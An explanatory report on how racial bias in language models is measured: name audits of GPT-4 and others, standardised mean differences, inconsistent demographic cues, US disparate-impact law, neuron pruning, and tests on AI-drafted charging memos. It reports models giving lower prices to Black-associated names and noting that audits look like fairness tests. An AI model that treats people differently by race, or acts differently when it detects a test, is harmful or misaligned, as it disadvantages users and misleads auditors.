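# Racial bias in large language models: how it is measured, and whether switching off neurons reduces it

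## What do "racial bias", "neuron" and "localised fix" mean for a language model?

A large language model is a program that builds an answer to a request by computing which words are likely to come next. Racial bias here means a difference in the model's answers caused by a signal of race in the request. Researchers have looked for such differences in advice on prices and salaries, in medical triage, and in legal work such as charging and sentencing. Some have also searched inside the models for the parts responsible, hoping to switch them off.

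A user who wants to buy a bicycle from another person might ask a model what to offer. *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) put this request to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and varied the seller's name. The suggested price fell when the name changed from Hunter Becker to Jamal Washington. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 a similar question 100 times for each of 40 names. GPT-4's opening offers averaged $226 for white men's names and $86 for Black men's names.

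That was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and not every audit finds a gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The bicycle example shows what a model can do, but it is weak evidence of how often models do it.

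### What counts as bias

A racial cue is whatever signals race in a request: a name, a dialect or an outright statement. Let *x* stand for the request with the seller's name left blank, and *Y* for the price in the answer. The bias on that request is then

$$\text{bias}(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, \text{Black-associated name}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x, \text{white-associated name}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many names and many runs. The repeated runs matter because a model picks its words partly at random, and can price the same bicycle differently from one run to the next. For GPT-4's offers to men, the bias is 86 − 226, or −$140.

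Only the name changes between requests, so the name causes the lower price, but it is harder to establish why. "Jamal Washington" may suggest a race, an income or a neighbourhood. When Salinas and colleagues asked about houses, some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived where prices per square foot were higher. Other cues can remain after the name is removed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models make racist decisions from dialect alone, and that the prose of a de-identified résumé can still reveal the writer's demographic group.

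Much of the older research on bias measured stereotyped associations instead. A researcher might test whether a model's internal representations of a group lie close to those of unpleasant words, or give it the sentence "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and ask who was late. Salinas and colleagues point out that these associations may be only loosely connected to the advice a model gives in a negotiation. The associations can also be useful. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, note that a model needs to have the association between women and shopping to recognise it as a stereotype.

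Unequal accuracy is a separate fault, in which a model answers factual questions correctly less often when they mention one group. Measuring it requires an answer key, and none exists for an opening offer on a bicycle that the request does not describe. Even with an answer key, a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still give them different prices. For example, if it misjudges two identical bicycles by $70 each, too high for one seller and too low for the other, it is equally accurate for both sellers even though its prices differ by $140.

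People may also want a model to treat groups differently in some cases. Wang and colleagues give legal examples: the US compulsory draft applies to men and not women, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A model that ignored these distinctions would be wrong about the law. Yet 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models that they reviewed are based on the idea that groups should be treated identically. Salinas and colleagues give a more disputable example, in which a model gives more cautious investment advice to racial minorities. Some would defend this because race correlates with wealth and low-risk investments generally suit people with less money, while others would call it paternalistic.

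The definition above gives a number that doesn't resolve that dispute. Whether the number reflects a wrong is a separate judgement. Someone could argue that the model is estimating Jamal Washington's income, and from that the quality of the bicycle. We can't tell from the measurement whether that excuses a lower offer.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law divides discrimination into two categories, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a name audit does not fit neatly into either. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of race. The Fourteenth Amendment generally forbids governments from doing this, and federal and state statutes forbid private parties from doing it in most of their decisions. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification.

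The U.S. Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The power company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers and neither had a significant relation to doing the job well, so the Court held them unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, a claim now goes through three steps:

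1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires a discriminatory purpose, not just unequal effects. Disparate-impact claims therefore depend on statutes, mainly in employment, credit and housing.

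Calling the bicycle result disparate treatment would require intent, and it is unclear what intent would mean for a model. The audit also varies a name rather than race itself, although Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that some legal scholars consider this distinction mistaken. They prefer to read the result as disparate impact, which is a closer fit, but an audit supplies only part of the proof. It shows a disparity but not whether the disparity is justified, which depends on how the model is used. *Griggs* is also an imperfect parallel because Duke Power applied one rule to everybody, whereas here the price changes with the name. This counts as a neutral practice only if the practice is taken to be the use of the model, whatever happens inside it.

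Disparate impact is also losing federal support. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel challenged the guidance of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion mainly argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. Under its interpretation, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

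This is the government's position, not a court ruling. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Meanwhile, federal agencies have dropped their disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal funds. The Justice Department did so in December 2025, followed by the Interior and Transportation departments in May and June 2026, according to a separate National Law Review article.

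### One prompt through a transformer

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, like most current language models, is a transformer, which is a stack of layers that all have the same design. It has 32 layers.

The program first cuts the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting point of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer makes two additions to it:

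$$h \leftarrow h + \text{attention}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{FFN}(h)$$

The attention step moves information between tokens. It consists of many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Stacked into matrices, these give the head's output:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

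The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that earlier token's value the head copies forward. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model produces the price at the end of the prompt, after the seller's name, so "Jamal" can affect the price only through the attention heads.

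The second addition comes from the feed-forward block (FFN), which processes each token separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, write it as

$$\text{FFN}(h) = W_{\text{down}} \cdot \theta(W_{\text{up}}\,h)$$

Here $W_{\text{up}}$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ are tables of weights fixed in training, and θ is a simple non-linear function. Each entry of $\theta(W_{\text{up}}h)$ is the activation of one neuron, a single number for each token. The same formula can be written as a sum over neurons:

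$$\text{FFN}(h) = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* and $w_i$ is its column of $W_{\text{down}}$. So each neuron has one fixed vector that it can add to the residual stream, and its activation determines how much of that vector goes in. Llama's version has an extra matrix, a "gate", that helps set the activations, but the sum keeps this form. Usage varies somewhat: Ma and colleagues also count as neurons the individual units of the queries, keys and values.

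After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A racial cue biases the answer by shifting these probabilities. For instance, it might make "100" slightly more likely as an opening offer and "250" slightly less likely, so any single answer can look normal.

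### Setting a neuron to zero

Pruning a neuron, also called ablation, means fixing $a_i$ at zero for every token of every request. Its term drops out of the sum, and every other weight stays the same. Later layers then receive a slightly different residual stream, so their activations also shift. Pruning removes anything else the neuron did along with its part in the bias. Ma and colleagues prune an attention head in much the same way, by setting its values to zero so that the head adds nothing, whatever the attention weights are. A localised fix scores a model's components to find those most responsible for a behaviour, a step called localisation, and then prunes them.

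An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that pruning can act selectively. They asked models whether there should be an effort to raise the representation of Black or white Americans in various occupations. For some occupations, the correct answer in the benchmark is one of the two groups, and for others it is neither. The researchers told the model which principle applied, equal treatment or attention to group differences, then gave it the opposite label and recorded how each neuron's activation changed. In each layer, they switched off the 100 neurons most strongly associated with the correct principle. Correct answers fell by about 17% on average where group differences mattered, and by about 35% where equal treatment was right. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced correct answers much less.

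They chose the neurons afresh for each question, so the result cannot show that the same neurons matter across questions. But some of a model's neurons support equal treatment, and pruning meant to make the model fairer could remove them.

Retraining, prompting and filtering don't require anyone to know where in the model the bias is. Retraining feeds the model examples and adjusts its weights, usually many of them, until its answers change. Prompting leaves the weights alone and changes the request. When Salinas and colleagues described the bicycle and added its $500 book value, GPT-4's average offers were $396 for white men's names and $394 for Black men's. Filtering screens what goes into the model or what comes out. Filtering outputs suits this problem badly, because an offer of $86 looks harmless until somebody compares it with the offer another seller would have got. A deployer can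 remove names from the input, but this makes the answers somewhat less personalised and leaves the other cues in place.

### One location or many

A pruned neuron is switched off for every request, whatever the topic. If the same neurons contribute to both the low bicycle price and a harsher charging memo, pruning them could reduce both biases. Ma and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, a small number of "biased neurons" encode racial bias as a general concept and affect answers in every domain. In the other, bias is diffuse and depends heavily on context, with separate mechanisms for each kind of task.

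Racial bias has different causes in different areas of human society, which gives some reason to expect bias in a model to be task-specific. Ma and colleagues observe that researchers trace racial bias in policing partly to who joins the police and how the media cover crime, and bias in hiring to beliefs about productivity and to people hearing about jobs through racially homogeneous social circles. A model trained on human writing might learn these as separate patterns. But the same names signal race in all of these settings, so a model could save computation by working out race once and reusing the result.

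If bias sits in a few general components, searches based on purchase prompts and on finance prompts should find largely the same neurons, and pruning the neurons found in one setting should reduce bias in the other. If each task relies on its own components, the two sets of neurons should overlap little, and pruning one set should not reduce bias in the other setting. Julian Nyarko, a co-author of the pruning study, leans towards the task-specific view and told Stanford University (2025) that bias "shifts depending on context".

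Whether a bias is general or task-specific also affects who can address it. A developer, the company that trains a general model, could remove a general bias once for everybody. Task-specific bias would be more for the deployer to address, since the deployer is the organisation that uses the model for a particular job and knows that job.

Racial bias may be partly shared across tasks and partly specific to each, because detecting race and acting on it are separate operations. The method in *Fairness Pruning* looks for neurons that react differently when only a demographic attribute in the prompt changes. A neuron can pass that test by detecting that Jamal Washington is probably Black, without influencing the price the model gives for a bicycle. A model could detect race in one shared place and use it to set prices, salaries or criminal sentences in several others. In that case, an edit to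 the shared part might carry over to new tasks, while an edit to the pricing part would reduce bias only in prices.

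## How is racial bias measured in a model's answers?

Researchers usually test for racial bias with an audit study, in which they change only a racial cue in a request, such as a name, and compare the model's answers. The method comes from research on human decisions and dates back to the civil rights movement, when pairs of testers who looked and behaved alike apart from their race applied for the same jobs or homes.

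In the best-known version, researchers send résumés instead of people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), applicants with white names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black names about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, résumé quality can't explain the gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, cite a later experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1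 percentage points.

The same design works on a language model and is easier to run. An employer who received one résumé under two names would probably notice, so a field experiment has to spread names across many résumés and compare averages. Researchers can send a model the same request under every name, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others. They can also repeat the request hundreds of times and ask for answers that employers rarely give to strangers, such as a salary figure for every applicant.

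### The "What's in a Name?" audit

Salinas and colleagues audited GPT-4 using five situations in which someone wants advice about a named person: buying something from them, predicting a chess match, predicting an election, ranking a new athlete, and making a first salary offer. Most situations came in several versions, such as buying a bicycle, a car or a house, which gave 14 requests in all. They wrote each request at three levels of context. The lowest gave little beyond the name. The middle added a description, such as the bicycle's make and model, and the highest also added a relevant number, such as the bicycle's $500 book value.

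The audit used 42 prompt templates and 40 first names, and repeated each combination 100 times, producing 168,000 answers. The names came from a survey of how Americans perceive names, with ten for each combination of race and gender. The researchers used names instead of stating race because GPT-4 often refused to answer when they stated it.

The table shows GPT-4's average answers to six of the 14 requests, with Black-associated names before the slash and white-associated names after it.

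| Request | Little context | With a description | With a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | $74 / $154 | $338 / $342 | $394 / $394 |
| Offer for a car | $16,410 / $18,718 | $8,175 / $8,199 | $12,315 / $12,461 |
| Offer for a house | $351,640 / $348,488 | $275,710 / $302,528 | $449,412 / $449,675 |
| Salary for a software developer | $75,828 / $74,488 | $69,580 / $69,550 | $109,963 / $109,943 |
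| Chance of winning a city council seat (%) | 43 / 43 | 43 / 43 | 45 / 52 |
| Basketball ranking (higher is better) | 55 / 53 | 85 / 79 | 56 / 56 |

Salinas and colleagues conclude that most of their scenarios disadvantaged Black-associated names, and Black women's names most of all. They included a basketball scenario because they expected a stereotype to favor Black-associated names there, and it did. The individual results are less uniform than their conclusion suggests. For example, GPT-4's salary offers to software developers were slightly higher for Black-associated names.

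Adding a description had mixed effects. It nearly closed the gap for the bicycle but opened one of about $27,000 for the house, where there had been almost none. Adding a number worked much better, and most gaps in the last column are tiny.

The name seems to have had little influence because the number in each request almost determined the answer. The basketball request gave the range in which similar players had ranked, 40th to 50th. GPT-4 then gave the same rank every time, and the score of 56 in the table corresponds to 45th place, the middle of that range. The chess request gave the players' Elo ratings, 1800 against 1600. GPT-4 gave the named player a 76% chance on average for every group, which matches the standard Elo formula.

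In the city council request, by contrast, the number was the $300,000 that the candidate had raised, which nobody can convert into a chance of winning without more information. With that number included, white-associated names gained a seven-point advantage that they didn't have without it. A deployer who wants to reduce bias with numerical anchors therefore needs a number that bears directly on the answer, and many tasks don't have one.

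GPT-4o and Mistral Large showed the same pattern as GPT-4. Without further context, GPT-4o's average bicycle offers were $150 for Black-associated names and $181 for white-associated ones, and Mistral Large's were $172 and $189. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the audit is weaker evidence about current models than about earlier ones.

### The standardised mean difference

A gap in dollars can't be compared with a gap in election chances, or even with a gap in dollars for a much more expensive item. Researchers often convert both into a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two groups' average answers divided by their pooled standard deviation:

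$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{Black}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{white}}}{s_p}, \qquad s_p = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{Black}}^2 + s_{\text{white}}^2}{2}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's average answer and $s$ is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around the average. The formula for $s_p$ applies when both groups have the same number of answers. Suppose a model's offers average $400 for sellers with Black-associated names and $430 for sellers with white-associated names, with a pooled standard deviation of $50. The SMD is (400 − 430) / 50 = −0.60. If both sets of offers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen offer from the white-associated group is higher than one from the Black-associated group about 66% of the time.

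An SMD depends on the spread of the answers as much as on the gap. A $30 gap gives an SMD of −3 if the standard deviation is $10, but −0.1 if it is $300. Researchers who judge a fix by the SMD can therefore underestimate how much it reduced the dollar gap, which is what someone selling a car would care about. Adding context and a number to the car request cut GPT-4's gap from $2,308 to $146, about a sixteenfold reduction. But the answers also became much less scattered, so the SMD fell only by about half, from about −0.52 to −0.27, based on the confidence intervals that Salinas and colleagues published.

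The SMD also compares only averages. Ma and colleagues, who use it to judge their pruning experiments, point out that it can miss differences in variance and skew and that extreme answers can distort it. For example, a model might always offer one group $400, but offer the other $200 half the time and $600 half the time. Both groups average $400, so the SMD is zero even though the model treats them very differently. As a check, Ma and colleagues also computed the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers for one group would have to move, on average, to match the distribution for the other. In this example, it is $200. In their data, the two measures led to similar conclusions.

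Averages can also combine groups that a model treats differently. The $80 racial gap in GPT-4's bicycle offers is the average of a $140 gap between white and Black men and a $20 gap between white and Black women. White women ($81) received slightly lower offers than Black men ($86). Most of the apparent racial gap comes from unusually high offers to white men.

### Repeated requests and yes/no answers

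One answer per name is weak evidence of bias because a model's answers vary by chance. If its offers have a standard deviation of $50, two single answers will typically differ by about $70 through chance alone, which could hide a real gap of $30. With 100 answers per group, the chance variation in the gap between the group averages falls to about $7.

Repeating a question many times doesn't make up for testing too few names. A thousand answers about Hunter Becker measure precisely how the model responds to that name, but they can't show whether it responds the same way to other white-associated names. Salinas and colleagues therefore also compared the 40 names one by one. They found that Black-associated names did systematically worse, and that the result wasn't driven by a few outliers.

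A model can give different answers to the same request, even when researchers set it to always choose its most likely next word, which is meant to remove randomness. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* recommends measuring this noise by sending identical requests twice. It cites an experiment in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of such pairs. Without this baseline, researchers who find that changing the patient's race alters 8% of an agent's decisions can't tell how many would have changed anyway.

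Salinas and colleagues asked for numbers because a yes-or-no answer can hide a gap. A model might rate one applicant a few points higher out of 100 and still recommend interviewing both. Even when the gap does affect some decisions, pass/fail results carry less information than scores. If the gap is small and the scores follow a bell curve, researchers need about 1.6 times as many pass/fail results as scores to detect it when half of the applicants pass, and more than four times as many when only one in twenty does.

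Salinas and colleagues suggest that this may be why an early audit by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) found no racial bias in how models matched résumés to jobs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, instead attribute that result to differences in education and experience between the résumés, which made the effect of race hard to isolate. Their own audit shows that yes/no answers can reveal bias if there are enough of them. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5 made the same decision about both applicants in 94% of the pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times, so the gap in selection rates was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

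Yes/no answers are also useful because they often match the decision a deployer would make. A model can score two groups slightly differently without changing who gets an interview.

### What a name signals besides race

Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names on the study's résumés, but this may not hold for a model. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage, notes that names vary in how strongly they signal race and that the signal is mixed up with socioeconomic status.

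Names also signal age and differ in popularity. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave small open models a sentence with a blank and asked which of two names fitted it better. Across 300,000 answers, gender had the largest effect of the four traits studied, followed by age, popularity and race. The order of the options had a larger effect than any of these traits. Depending on the model, the first name was roughly 2.5 to 22 times as likely to be chosen as the second. Filling in a blank is far from a real decision, but the result shows that a race gap could partly be an age or popularity gap unless researchers match the names on those traits.

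Surnames create a similar problem. In their audit, Salinas and colleagues gave every Black-associated name the surname Washington and every white-associated name the surname Becker, because other surnames did not signal race consistently enough. As a result, anything else GPT-4 associates with "Washington" counts towards the racial gap. Keita and colleagues avoided this by using between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each group.

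A model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can keep some names whole and split others. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared how the tokenizers of 12 models handled about 7,500 fairly common first names. They found that 47.2% of white-associated names were kept whole by at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. A gap remained after they accounted for how common and how long the names were.

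They then compared whole and split names from the same race and gender group that were about equally common and equally long. Whether a name was whole or split predicted how strongly the models' internal states linked it to words such as "excellent" or "worried". The split itself may not be the cause, since other factors, such as how often a name appeared in a model's training text, could affect both whether it was split and how strongly it was linked to those words. Part of a measured racial gap could still reflect how a model handles particular names rather than what it associates with a race. How much this affects final answers is unclear, since Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a name made little difference to which name a model chose.

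### Different cues for the same race

If an audit measures how a model responds to race, it should give about the same result however race is signalled. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had treated them illegally. The researchers signalled the user's race through a first name, earlier conversations, an outright statement, or a question rewritten in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

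For each question, they recorded how far each cue moved the answer from the one given with no cue, then correlated these shifts between pairs of cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues affected the same questions in the same proportions.

Three lists of names, with little overlap between them, gave almost identical results, with correlations of about 0.99. Results from names and outright statements of race correlated at 0.84, but results from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only 0.49 on average. The type of cue influenced the answers more than the race it was meant to convey. Results for Black and white users correlated at 0.98 when their race was signalled in the same way, while results for users of the same race correlated at 0.66 when it was signalled in different ways.

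This instability can change the conclusion about which group a model favours. In eight of the study's nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other favouring white users. In 32% of cases, a researcher using a single cue would have found a different direction of bias from the one found with most cues.

One reason is that models often don't recognise the cue. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with Black-associated names as Black in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names. For Llama, the range was 5% to 11%. An audit that finds no gap between names may therefore show only that the model didn't connect the names with race. But a gap can appear even when the model doesn't identify the user's race. OLMo never guessed that an AAVE speaker was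 Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other models' answers.

Each cue also changes other things about the prompt. Rewriting a question in AAVE alters its grammar and reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. The dialect comparison is also weaker because its "white" version was the original question in standard English, with no cue added. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues and reporting each one separately. By that standard, most name audits measure bias in response to names, and calling this bias in response to race requires further evidence.

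### Stereotyped ratings, favourable hiring scores

The question a model answers can affect the measured bias as much as the racial cue does. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models label short biographies, a task that researchers and companies increasingly give to models. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name. The models answered 39 yes/no questions about the people described, such as whether they were aggressive, intelligent or worth hiring, and produced just over 4 million judgements.

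Many of the differences followed familiar stereotypes. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with Black-associated names aggressive more often, and 18 called them self-disciplined less often. Seventeen rated people with Asian-associated names as more intelligent, but 18 rated them as less confident.

Most of these gaps are small. The gap for aggression averaged 1.2 percentage points and was statistically significant in only one model after correction for the number of tests. The gap for self-discipline was larger, at 6 points, and was significant in seven models. The agreement between models is hard to attribute to chance, but the 18 models are not independent confirmations, because they were all given the same names and biographies and were probably trained on overlapping text.

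Hiring was the exception. All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable if the name was Black-associated, by 3.1 points on average, and the advantage for Arab-associated names was 7.6 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models specifically against name-based hiring discrimination, because it is the most familiar test of bias, and have overcorrected. This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't compare models before and after such training.

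A second experiment supports the idea that the correction is narrow. Törnberg wrote introductions with the same content in standard English and AAVE. Every model rated the AAVE writers less hireable, by 30.5 points on average, about ten times the advantage for Black-associated names. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because dialect changes the text the model judges as well as what it suggests about the writer. Still, someone who tested only names would have concluded that these models favour Black applicants.

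### Hiring audits and newer models

Older hiring audits found small gaps that did not consistently favor the same group. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to email job applicants about the outcome of their applications, without telling the models what the outcome was. Across more than 2 million emails, the gap between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates was 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, and Hispanic men often had the lowest rate. Small changes to the request altered the ranking of the groups. For example, Llama 2 13B accepted Black women most often when the request left out the applicant's qualifications, but white women most often when it described the applicant as somewhat qualified.

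Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 points, close to the gap among human employers, but none of the 13 models released since then significantly favoured them. Nine of the 13 favoured Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after correction for multiple tests. The other four, including GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model in the study, showed no significant gap.

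Gao and colleagues attribute the change to better training after 2023. This is plausible, but their comparison includes only one earlier model. The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants of any model they tested, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, gives a lower price for Jamal Washington's bicycle.

Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that varied gender and ethnicity. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 3%. The differences by race were less consistent across models. They were also harder to interpret, because the versions for each ethnic group listed different organisations and languages as well as different names.

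Other recent audits have found little or no bias. In *AgentFairBench*, only four of 34 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pain-management audit tested 17 models in 24 configurations, and none of its 1,386 comparisons across the whole panel remained significant after correction. The few differences that remained significant within a single model favoured Black patients. Results varied far more between configurations: the same white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. However, the audit measured opioid decisions much less precisely than pain ratings, and its first part could not rule out racial differences of around 20 percentage points in those decisions.

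Correcting for multiple comparisons matters because these audits make so many. With 36 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if names had no effect on a model's answers.

A finding of "no bias" is only meaningful if the audit could have detected bias. Vohra and Ravikiran tested theirs by adding artificial disparities of known size to the data. Their analysis recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The smallest gap they could detect varied by task but was at most 0.22 standard deviations, so the audit could detect a gap as large as the −0.60 in the example above but could miss a very small one. The models rated Black-associated names slightly higher than white-associated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction.

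They also found that the design of an audit can influence its result. When models ranked four candidates, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or ethnicity was 0.049. These estimates are too uncertain to be sure that position mattered more, but if an audit always listed white names first, researchers could easily mistake the effect of position for an effect of race.

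Models also tend to recognise an obvious test. When four candidates had identical profiles and different names, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. They also tied otherwise identical candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the equal rankings don't prove that they were hiding a preference. But such comparisons can't show how a model would treat real applicants, so Vohra and Ravikiran also varied the quality of the profiles. Only 2% of the models' descriptions of the request then mentioned a fairness test, and there was still no significant racial gap.

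Audits are less useful for deciding which model is the least biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten audit tools on ten frontier models. The tools generally detect bias but rank the models differently, so a deployer choosing the top-ranked model could easily pick a different one by using another tool. The tools agreed most on age bias, but even there the agreement was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and it was no longer statistically significant under the paper's standard rule for excluding uninformative results.

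## What have tests on criminal and other legal tasks found?

Tests on criminal cases have found racial bias in both directions, and one large experiment found almost none. Models convicted speakers of African American English more often than speakers of standard English. In a mock sexual assault trial, models convicted white defendants more often than Black ones. When a model drafted charging memos from police reports, the suspect's race made hardly any difference. The studies used different crimes, racial cues and models, so the results could all be correct.

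### Charging memos

A prosecutor who receives a police report must decide whether to charge the suspect, dismiss the case, or send the suspect to a diversion programme such as counselling. Prosecutors often explain the decision in a memo, and companies now sell AI tools that write the first draft. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested whether the suspect's race changes this draft. They randomly selected 20 real police reports of arrests for shoplifting or drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City.

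The researchers made 30 versions of each report, half with a Black man's name for the suspect and half with a white man's name. They also stated the suspect's race and gender, as real reports usually do, although California requires race-blind charging in certain contexts. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote 30 memos on each version under each of four prompts, which came from either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer and gave either brief or detailed instructions. The researchers then repeated this with reports altered to contain a legal flaw, for a total of more than 140,000 memos. Each memo came with a score out of 100, and scores above 50 favoured filing charges.

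White suspects' scores were about 0.45 points higher than Black suspects', so the model leaned very slightly towards prosecuting white suspects. Pulvino and colleagues estimated this gap in three regressions, and it was weakly significant in one and not significantly different from zero in the other two.

A gap this small is below what the experiment could reliably detect. The standard formula for the minimum detectable effect (MDE) is

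$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{1}{P(1-P)N}}\;\sigma$$

The value 1.96 is for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 is for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. *N* is the number of report versions, *P* is the share with white names, and σ is how much scores vary between versions of the same report. With 600 versions split evenly, the MDE is 0.229σ. Pulvino and colleagues calculate that this is between 0.9 and 2.5 points for plausible values of σ. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large racial gap on this task, but it can't distinguish a gap of half a point from zero. A gap that small would rarely change a recommendation, because average scores stayed above 50 under almost every condition.

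OpenAI may have trained this kind of racial bias out of the model. Pulvino and colleagues also suggest that the model favoured prosecution so strongly that race could not affect the score. If so, a racial gap should have appeared in the cases with severe legal flaws, where scores fell sharply. The gap was not reliably larger in those cases, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of a point or two.

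### The lean towards prosecution

The altered reports tested whether the model could recognise a weak case. Eight of the 20 had a minor flaw, such as a small inconsistency or a procedural error. Four had a problem with the evidence that might create reasonable doubt. The other eight had a flaw that undermined the whole case, such as a constitutional violation by the police or a fact that ruled out the offence.

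With the detailed defence prompt, minor and moderate flaws lowered the average score by only 4 to 6 points, while severe flaws lowered it by 35. With the brief defence prompt, even a severe flaw lowered the score by only about 15 points. The model sometimes mentioned a flaw but gave it little weight. In one drug case, the model wrote in its memo that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted that prosecutors would file charges.

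Pulvino and colleagues call this a "prosecutorial default bias" and emphasise that it persisted when the user was a defence lawyer. That persistence is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the defence prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, and a defence lawyer can expect charges without favouring them. A high score for an unaltered report isn't necessarily a mistake either, since each one described a real arrest. Moderate flaws had only a small effect under the prosecutor prompts, which is better evidence of a lean towards prosecution.

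The brief prompts also produced scores about 12 points higher than the detailed ones. The researchers interpret this as a stronger lean when the user gives less guidance, but part of the difference could come from the scale. The brief prompt asked for a score out of 10, while the detailed one asked for a score out of 100, and only the detailed one explained that 50 meant an evenly balanced case.

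They also searched the memos for words that suggest particular themes. With the detailed prosecutor prompt, over 40% of memos touched on public safety, even though the offences were nonviolent and the reports gave no criminal history. This figure is probably too high, because the keywords included "order" and "serious", which can appear in almost any legal memo.

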